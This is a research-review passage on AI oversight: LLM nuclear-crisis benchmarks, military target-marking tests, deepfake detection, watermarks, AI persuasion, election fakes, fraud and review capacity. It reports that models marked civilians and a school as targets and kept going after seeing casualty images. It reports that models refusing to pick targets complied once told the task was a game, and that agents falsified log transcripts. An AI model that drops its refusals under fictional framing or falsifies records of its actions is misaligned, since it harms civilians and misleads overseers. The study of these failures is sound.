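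The largest test used single questions instead of games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and most of those were threats. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) gives a nuclear rate of 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States.

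### Choosing targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November, tested the narrower task of marking targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated. The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half the models identified targets as soon as the testers asked, and almost all did so when told it was for a game.

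In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. In a second exercise, a model reported whether people were visible at each location, and a strike followed if it reported that they were. Most models continued the task after receiving pictures of the casualties. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, although it received a picture of the aftermath after 20 of its reports.

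The satellite images showed Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. A US strike had hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians. Many models marked the school. This result doesn't show that AI played any part in the strike. Vals AI neither asked the models to make strike decisions nor measured how accurate they would be in a working weapon. But a reviewer with 20 seconds per target would depend heavily on marks like these.

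### What a game can show about real command

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that war games between language models produce data about language models, not nuclear crises. In the Vals test, models that refused to pick targets usually agreed once they were told it was a game. If a model treats a simulated crisis as fiction, it may be more willing to use nuclear weapons in it than to recommend them to a real government.

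People also behave differently in games than in office, so a fair test would give people and models the same scenario. Payne cites an earlier comparison of this kind, using a crisis between the United States and China, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

Instructions can change the results considerably. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an existing war game, and concludes that calls to restrict such models are premature. This is encouraging for careful users, but a few different sentences could probably make a model escalate more. The games give good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can depend on wording and chance, but they can't show how often a leader would follow it.

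### Why leaders may still have time

Weapons may exchange fire in seconds, but going to war usually takes a political decision, and leaders can wait before making it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked it until it crashed, and the government protested instead of shooting back. But the missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Pakistan's leaders would have found it harder to wait if the missile had destroyed a barracks during a crisis.

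Leaders can also wait before firing if their weapons would survive a first strike, as missiles on hidden submarines probably would. A state that fears losing its weapons has more reason to fire early, whether or not it uses AI.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time. A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. If software cut the time needed to assess a warning from ten minutes to two, the president would gain eight minutes to consult advisers or wait for radar to confirm the attack. This would help only if the assessment were right and commanders did not use the eight minutes to prepare a faster launch.

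Automated systems are therefore unlikely to start a nuclear war on their own while people hold the authority to launch. But smaller clashes could still lead to one by changing what leaders believe. If automated cyberattacks disabled computers that a rival also used for nuclear command, the rival's leaders might conclude that a first strike was coming. They could then make a terrible mistake even if they took an hour to decide.

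### What the rules require

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. It does require testing and that people be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

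The Pentagon has said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own categories, of which only semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to a human in the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. With operator-supervised weapons the person is on the loop, and autonomous weapons are a separate category.

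In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). One aim, quoted by Senator Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision could shorten testing and endanger US troops and allies. Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for human judgment into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

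A United Nations expert group agreed in September 2026 that autonomous weapons need human control and judgment, though its report is not a treaty. The group accepted that people may exercise this control indirectly, through measures taken before the weapon is used.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind. These are political statements, and no outside inspector can verify them.

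They also don't cover Petrov's job, which was to judge a warning. A state could automate that job while a person still made the final decision. The Biden administration addressed this gap in 2022 by promising to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. A framework issued alongside its October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security applied the same rule to AI. Trump's order of June 2026 rescinded that memorandum and called for a new policy on AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

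## Can people and tools tell fabricated content from real?

Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because ground radar showed nothing. A reviewer who has only a photograph, a voice message or a scanned letter has no other source to check it against, and must judge it by how it looks or sounds. People are often bad at this, though their accuracy depends heavily on which fakes researchers show them.

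Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers, with 86,155 participants, on how well people detect deepfakes, which are fabricated content made with AI. Average accuracy was 55.5 per cent (confidence interval 48.9 to 62.1), where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 52.0 per cent for text (37.4 to 65.9), 53.2 for images (42.1 to 64.6), 57.3 for video (47.8 to 66.6) and 62.1 for audio (38.2 to 83.2). All these intervals include 50, but they are wide enough to be consistent with either no ability or a moderate one. The search ended in October 2024, before today's generators existed.

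### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

Someone who calls every item real scores 50 per cent in a test where half the items are fake, and catches no fakes at all. Researchers therefore separate *sensitivity*, which is how well a person tells the two kinds apart, from *bias*, which is the answer the person leans towards when unsure. Let H be the share of fakes that people call fake and F the share of real items that they call fake. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Then:

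sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A sensitivity of 0 means no ability to tell fabricated content from real. A person who is right 69 per cent of the time on both real and fabricated content has a sensitivity of 1, and one who is right 84 per cent of the time on both has a sensitivity of 2. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "real".

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of one person speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The fakes came from seven recent video generators. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6 per cent of the fakes and 76.0 per cent of the real clips. Each figure is based on about 1,150 answers, so the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, or somewhat more because each person answered many times.

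The volunteers caught 52.6 per cent of the fake clips and wrongly called 24 per cent of the real ones fake. Had they been guessing at that rate, they would have caught only 24 per cent of the fakes, less than half as many as they did. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6 per cent "barely above chance", but it should be compared with 24 per cent, not 50. The volunteers did much worse when the open-source generator LTX 2.3 had animated the first frame of a real video, catching only 25.2 per cent of those fakes.

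### Results for current generators

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged videos of crisis events. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim gave 87 people 36 clips of films, historical scenes and landscapes. People did much better with still portraits than with video. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found an average accuracy of 85.2 per cent among 1,664 adults who saw faces from two mid-2025 generators. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nearly the same sample and reported results for real and fake portraits separately.

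The last two columns below follow from the percentages.

| Study | Content | People | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | A person speaking | About 118 | 53% | 24% | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| *Can We Defend* | Crisis videos | 20 | 60% | 23% | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Films, history, landscapes | 87 | 57% | 36% | 0.5 | +0.1 |
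| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 1,667 | 85% | 14% | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Sarfraz and colleagues report that people are biased towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but in the study's own averages, people answered "AI" slightly less than half the time.

The good result for portraits may be largely due to the choice of images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately picked difficult pictures, and 165 users got only 54 per cent right. Age also mattered in the portrait study, where people in their twenties were right 88.5 per cent of the time and people in their sixties 65.9 per cent.

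People also struggle to detect cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-made only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Do training, expertise and context help?

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson on flaws in AI images, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points. Most of the gain came from trusting real images more, which is unusual because other training has often made people better at catching fakes but worse at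 accepting real images. The second test immediately followed the lesson, so it did not measure whether the gain lasts. Teaching people to look for malformed hands also becomes less useful as generators get better at drawing them.

*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found that attempts to improve people's performance had mixed results. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier work in which professional experience in forensics or face recognition did not reliably give people an advantage.

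Knowing who is supposed to be in a video might help people tell whether it is real. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants judged whether clips were authentic recordings of a named person. They rejected 73 per cent of the fakes and accepted 88 per cent of the real clips. Both figures are higher than in the test with unnamed speakers, but the two tests used different videos, so the name may not be the reason.

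These laboratory tests can make fakes harder to spot than in ordinary life, because they usually remove the sender, the surrounding story and often the sound, all of which could give a fake away. But participants also know that some items are fake and look for flaws, while someone scrolling through messages may never wonder whether an item is real. The laboratory figures are best read as a measure of how well people can judge from the file alone.

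### How automatic detectors work, and why they fail

Most automatic detectors are classifiers. Developers train them on many real and fake examples until they give the fakes higher scores, and the operator then picks a threshold above which a file counts as fake. According to *AIGI-26* (2026), a new test collection of AI images, existing detectors use traces such as irregular relations between neighbouring pixels. A new generator may leave different traces, in which case the detector has few signs it can recognise.

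Shykula and colleagues tested their clips on nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They measured the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real video, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. One detector scored 94 per cent on a collection of face manipulations but 50 per cent on the new clips, where the best of the nine scored 70 per cent. Another scored 14 per cent on clips from the commercial generator Grok Imagine, so it usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real videos.

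They then retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-source generator. Its score rose from 67 to 97 per cent on Grok Imagine and from 77 to 96 per cent on Google's Veo, although its training data included clips from neither. On a third commercial generator, Kling, its score stayed at about 70 per cent. Retraining on a different open-source generator lowered the average score. Outdated training data therefore explains much of the failure, but a developer could not easily have predicted which new data would help.

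General-purpose AI models are an alternative. Kim and colleagues gave 19 of them the portrait test. GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.8 per cent right (89.8 to 95.8), better than people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also called 23 per cent of the real photographs fake, and Claude Opus 4.8 called 68 per cent of them fake. Across six runs with different example images, the models changed their answer at least once for about a quarter of the portraits. The portraits came from generators a year older than the best models, so the test was easier than a fraud investigator's task.

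Fakes that start from real material are particularly hard to detect. In the crisis-video study, AI models trained to spot generated video detected 70.5 per cent of clips made from a text description alone, but only 28.3 per cent when the generator was also given a first and last frame.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose the hypothetical insurer scans one letter with each of its 60,000 daily claims. One per cent of the letters are fake, and the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of the fake letters and 95 per cent of the genuine ones.

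| | Fake letters | Genuine letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 570 | 2,970 | 3,540 |
| Passed | 30 | 56,430 | 56,460 |
| Total | 600 | 59,400 | 60,000 |

Only 570 of the 3,540 alarms (16 per cent) are correct. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of fake and genuine letters, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The insurer's staff can examine 1,200 claims a day, and the alarms alone would come to almost three times that number. The company could raise the detector's alarm threshold. If the detector then caught 80 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the genuine letters, it would raise 1,074 alarms a day, of which 45 per cent would be correct. The staff could handle that number, but 120 fake letters would get through each day instead of 30. These figures also assume that the detector has kept up with whatever generator the criminals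 use.

### Provenance records and watermarks

Instead of searching for traces of forgery, software can mark a file when it creates it. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that says where it came from and how it was changed. The main standard is C2PA, whose records users see as "Content Credentials". It works in four steps:

1. A camera or an AI tool creates a file and writes a record of how it did so.
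2. It computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's exact contents, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
3. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature with a matching public key and compute the hash again.
4. If someone has altered the file or the record, the check fails.

A valid record proves that the holder of the key signed this account of this file, but not that the account is true. For example, a camera could add a valid record to a photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

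A watermark is a hidden pattern in content, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels that people don't notice but matching software can find. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50 per cent of the time. If watermarked text uses it 60 per cent of the time, a 1,000-word essay contains about 600 favoured words instead of 500, which is more than six standard deviations above chance. A 50-word message would contain about 30 instead of 25, a difference that occurs by chance quite often.

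Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool processed the file, but the tool may only have brightened a genuine photograph. The absence of a watermark or provenance record proves very little, partly because screenshots, uploads and format changes can all remove the record. OpenAI says it puts both on images from ChatGPT because watermarks can survive a screenshot better and records carry more information. Watermarks can also fail, for example when someone rewords a marked text.

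Use of these marks has spread quickly. Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to a company figure cited in the maxrave.dev blog post *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. OpenAI now uses SynthID too. Its public checking tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but recognises only content that OpenAI's own products have processed. In August 2026 Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that such measures do nothing about images from companies that choose not to mark them. People who run an open-source generator on their own computers can usually leave the mark out.

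### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video those systems generate. Providers of older systems had until 2 December. Organisations must also tell their audience when they publish deepfakes, or when they publish AI-written text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (William Fry, *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*).

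The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can comply. It states that no single technique is usually enough, so it calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. According to the press-standards body IPTC, companies that sign the code must also forbid users from deliberately removing the metadata.

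These rules should make it easier to recognise AI content made by people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. But a criminal who needs a fake hospital letter will look for a tool that leaves no mark. Marking could even help the criminal a little if people start to assume that unmarked content is genuine.

### When the reviewer's evidence is false

Reviewers catch fewer forgeries when the forgeries are convincing, even if they have plenty of time and take care. In Kamali and colleagues' study, analysts could look at each image for as long as they liked, but before training they still got 28 per cent wrong. This failure is therefore different from overload or careless approval, and more time with the same file may not help.

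Evidence from outside a file can show whether its content is fabricated. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, an AI-generated image on social media showed severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had carried out safety inspections. Because someone could go and look at the bridge, Network Rail did not have to judge whether the image was real. The check delayed 32 trains, Kamali and colleagues report.

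Such checks take up reviewers' time. The insurer's reviewers each examine 40 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. If each claim also needed a five-minute call to the hospital, the whole team would get through about 850 claims a day instead of 1,200. Easily made forgeries can therefore make a review backlog worse even if the reviewers catch every one.

Automated reviewers that read only the forged letter have the same weakness. Logs are also unreliable when agents can write to them, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation showed. A digital signature can prove that nobody changed a log entry after signing, but not that the entry was true when an agent wrote it. A record made by separate software that the agent cannot alter is much stronger evidence of what the agent did.

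## Does fabricated content change what people believe and do?

A person who mistakes a fake for a genuine record may not act on it. Fabricated content harms people when it gives them false beliefs, changes their votes, cheats them out of money or makes them doubt genuine evidence. There is good evidence that it helps fraudsters, but no study has shown that AI fakes changed the result of a national election.

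Much of the research on AI and belief is about argument. Experiments on persuasive chatbots are weak evidence about deepfakes because the two influence people in different ways. A chatbot can list reasons to raise a tax, and its user can disagree with them. A voice-cloned recording of the finance minister announcing the tax is a fake record, and it works only if listeners think the minister really spoke.

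### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, a persuasive conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

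The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than a point. But the most persuasive models were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

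When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. People apparently responded to the number of claims, whether or not they were true.

Human persuaders can't produce claims at that rate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. They changed length and speed together, so the test can't show which mattered more.

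### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss whatever issue the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who mostly chose the subject themselves. They built a working AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

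The researchers also treated one survey question, on paying people $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On the main attitude scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

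The covert assistant brought up the subject of basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers changed the platform after five weeks to encourage talk about economics. Even among the people it did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result. Users also became slightly more likely to rate the assistant as biased and less willing to recommend it.

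The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If only 40 per cent of that effect lasted a month, as in the British experiments, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect.

These results lessen the worry that a company could sway people by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, at least when the instructions are as restrained as these were. An effect of one percentage point, if real, could still decide a very close election.

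### Fakes in elections

Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that AI deception had not had the large effects many commentators predicted, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections and found that half involved no attempt to deceive.

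In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. Nobody knows how many stayed home because of it.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, measured how many people saw such content. They ran a detector on images from almost 188,000 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit around election day, and it flagged 5.9 per cent as AI-made. In a validation test, the detector caught 78 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of real images. If those rates held for the election images, about 6.6 per cent of them were AI-made, and roughly one flagged image in eight was real.

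On X, posts with flagged images made up about 8 per cent of the sample but attracted only 0.5 per cent of the views. Politically harmful ones attracted 0.1 per cent. About half of the flagged images were harmless satire or unrelated to politics. Realistic fabrications were less common but drew more views than most other political categories, so a few fakes could matter even though average views were low.

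By the US midterms of November 2026, AI-generated material had become common in campaigns. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. More than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

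The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 AI ads by September. That count includes any ad with AI-made visuals as well as deepfakes, so many of the ads may not have deceived anyone.

Spending figures show how much material campaigns paid to promote, but they don't measure its effect on voters. *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports an October poll that could count as fooled only people who had later recognised a fake. Those people also may not have changed their votes. To measure whether the ads changed votes, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

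### Fraud

A fraudster needs to deceive only one person for long enough to get the money. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

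The employee was right to be suspicious and to want better evidence, but the fraud worked because the criminals also controlled the video call. Calling the financial officer back on a known number would probably have exposed them, and requiring a second person to independently approve large transfers might have too.

Official figures give only a rough idea of how much fraud involves AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime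 stats*.

This is the first count, so it cannot show a trend. It also depends on what victims write in their complaints. Someone who never realises that a voice was cloned will not mention AI, and the FBI warned that its figures may be too low. But a victim might also mention AI because a fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program, even if the fraudster used no fabricated recording.

The Arup fraud resembles business email compromise, which cost victims $3 billion in 2025 by the FBI's count. Criminals can commit that kind of fraud with just a convincing email, so most of the $3 billion may not involve deepfakes.

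### The liar's dividend

Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried during the midterm campaign that voters would fall for fakes and also start to doubt genuine footage. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a candidate.

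This doubt can help people who have done something wrong. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then saw a hypothetical response from the politician. In some versions, the politician claimed the story was misinformation, either to create doubt about what was true or to rally supporters against the other side.

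Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among supporters of different parties. They worked better than apologising or staying silent, according to Williamson in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. The claims worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media, and in a further experiment fact-checking could remove the politician's gain in support.

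The result for video may not last. The experiments took place before today's video generators existed, and a politician caught on camera can now more believably claim the footage is fake. Repeating the experiments now would show whether video still protects against false denials.

Other researchers have measured trust in genuine material more directly. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported in 2020 that a deepfake of Barack Obama was more likely to leave British participants uncertain than to deceive them, and that those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. In 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot fake videos but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones.

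*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. General warnings about AI lowered participants' trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the article's content afterwards significantly reduced its influence.

These experiments measured short-term reactions, so they can't show whether AI has lowered public trust in true news over the years. They also didn't test the decisions that matter most in the three-link scenario, such as whether a manager dismisses a genuine alarm as fake.

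### Are the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown, mainly because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already held far more false content than anyone could read, and most people paid little attention to it. Those who consumed a lot of it tended to seek it out because it suited what they already believed. If this is right, making false content easier to produce mostly adds to the material that nobody reads.

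The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* argues that better or more personal fakes would probably make little difference. People who spread misinformation could already produce convincing material, and polish can make content look less authentic. It adds that AI does little to improve the systems that deliver a targeted message to a particular person, who will often ignore it.

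The Canadian view counts and the covert chatbot's small effect fit this argument. The large effects in the survey experiments don't contradict it, because the researchers supplied the audience. The argument applies less to fraud, where the criminal chooses the victim and contacts them directly.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a warning that *Science* published in 2026, describes how propaganda could get around the limit on demand by reaching people who don't seek it out. A malicious AI swarm is a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions, with little human oversight and on several platforms at once. Such agents could join a parents' forum, chat about schools for months, and then begin to express the same political opinion in different words. The parents would see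 what looked like agreement among their peers, although a thousand accounts might represent one operator's view.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. They also cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They see this as an example of the limits of campaigns that rely on human labour, and say AI could overcome those limits. A sceptic would reply that the operation was limited by its audience's lack of interest, and that AI does not change this.

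There is little evidence so far of AI swarms in use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from simple botnets and from invented personas that people direct, and concludes that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be widely deployed. A recent Iranian operation seems to have relied on human-directed personas. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories, which therefore reached readers who had not gone looking for propaganda. It is unknown how many of those readers believed them.

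Several observations could help to settle the dispute:

| What to observe | Result that would favour the sceptics | Result that would favour the swarm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the content | Mostly people who already seek out similar material | Many people who had not looked for it |
| What happens as output grows | The total audience stays about the same | The audience grows too |
| A field experiment with many coordinated personas | Opinions move as little as they did with one covert chatbot | Opinions move much more, and the change lasts for weeks |

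Finding a large swarm would not be enough to show that it changed opinions, because the Russian operation was large too. Researchers would need to know who saw the swarm's posts and whether their opinions changed more than those of similar people who had not seen them. The platforms hold most of the data on who saw what, so outside researchers would need their cooperation.

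## What keeps oversight from falling behind?

A remedy for the oversight gap has to reduce the number of decisions, raise the share that people review, raise the catch rate, shorten the detection lag or limit the harm from each error. The company in the earlier example makes 100,000 decisions a day, gets 1 per cent of them wrong and has enough staff to review 4,000. The table shows how many errors would get through each day after a single change.

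| Change | Wrong decisions that pass each day |
|---|---|
| None | 972 |
| Reviewers recognise every error they see, instead of 70 per cent | 960 |
| Software picks the 4,000 cases so that they contain half of all errors | 650 |
| The company halves the number of decisions | 472 |

These results depend on the company reviewing only a small share of its decisions. If people reviewed every decision and missed 30 per cent of the errors, 300 errors would pass, while perfect reviewers would let none through. Catching a larger share of errors therefore matters most where a person must approve each case.

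### Limiting what comes in

Halving the number of decisions prevents 500 errors a day, but also 49,500 correct decisions. Limiting the number of decisions gives up some of the speed that was the reason to automate, so it makes most sense where errors are serious and many of the decisions have little value.

Some institutions already use such limits. Naito notes that in 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, restricted each person to two submissions a month. A count is a crude measure of work, however, because a patent application with three claims and ten pages takes much less time to examine than one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 cited documents. Naito proposes that software count such features and convert them into a workload score, with a cap on the total score that reviewers accept. This would avoid having to judge the content first, which would either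 take up reviewers' time or rely on an AI system that may be wrong.

In Naito's simulations, this design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if the limit's effect on the workload faded within about six years. Because the simulations use assumed growth rates, they show how such a limit could delay overload but not how long the delay would last in a real patent office. Naito also acknowledges that limits can delay urgent cases and that rich applicants can pay to get around them.

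A company can directly limit its own decision-making agents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date on which it stops unless someone renews it. The paper cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but it treats the figure as rough, and a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. A register would remove forgotten agents but would not limit the number of approved ones.

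According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, careful review also uses up the time that automation was meant to save. If an AI system does an analyst's thinking, the only way to verify the result may be to repeat the analysis. Other work takes far less time to check than to produce. For example, a reviewer can test a billing program with one refund, or run a proof checker on a proof.

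### Reviewing by stakes

Most organisations can't review everything, so they have to choose what to review and how closely. An insurer might require a person to approve any payment above $50,000, have staff watch mid-sized payments and step in when something looks odd, and check only statistics for the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the last arrangement as a human *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

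This works if the organisation can recognise the important cases in advance. Attackers can also learn a fixed threshold and stay below it. The criminals in the insurance example kept each bill under $900, so reviewers would have seen none of their claims if the threshold had been $50,000. The insurer would still need to review random samples of claims below the threshold and limit the total it pays to new claimants.

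Breast-cancer screening is the strongest example of people reviewing less without missing more. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, software scored the images for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

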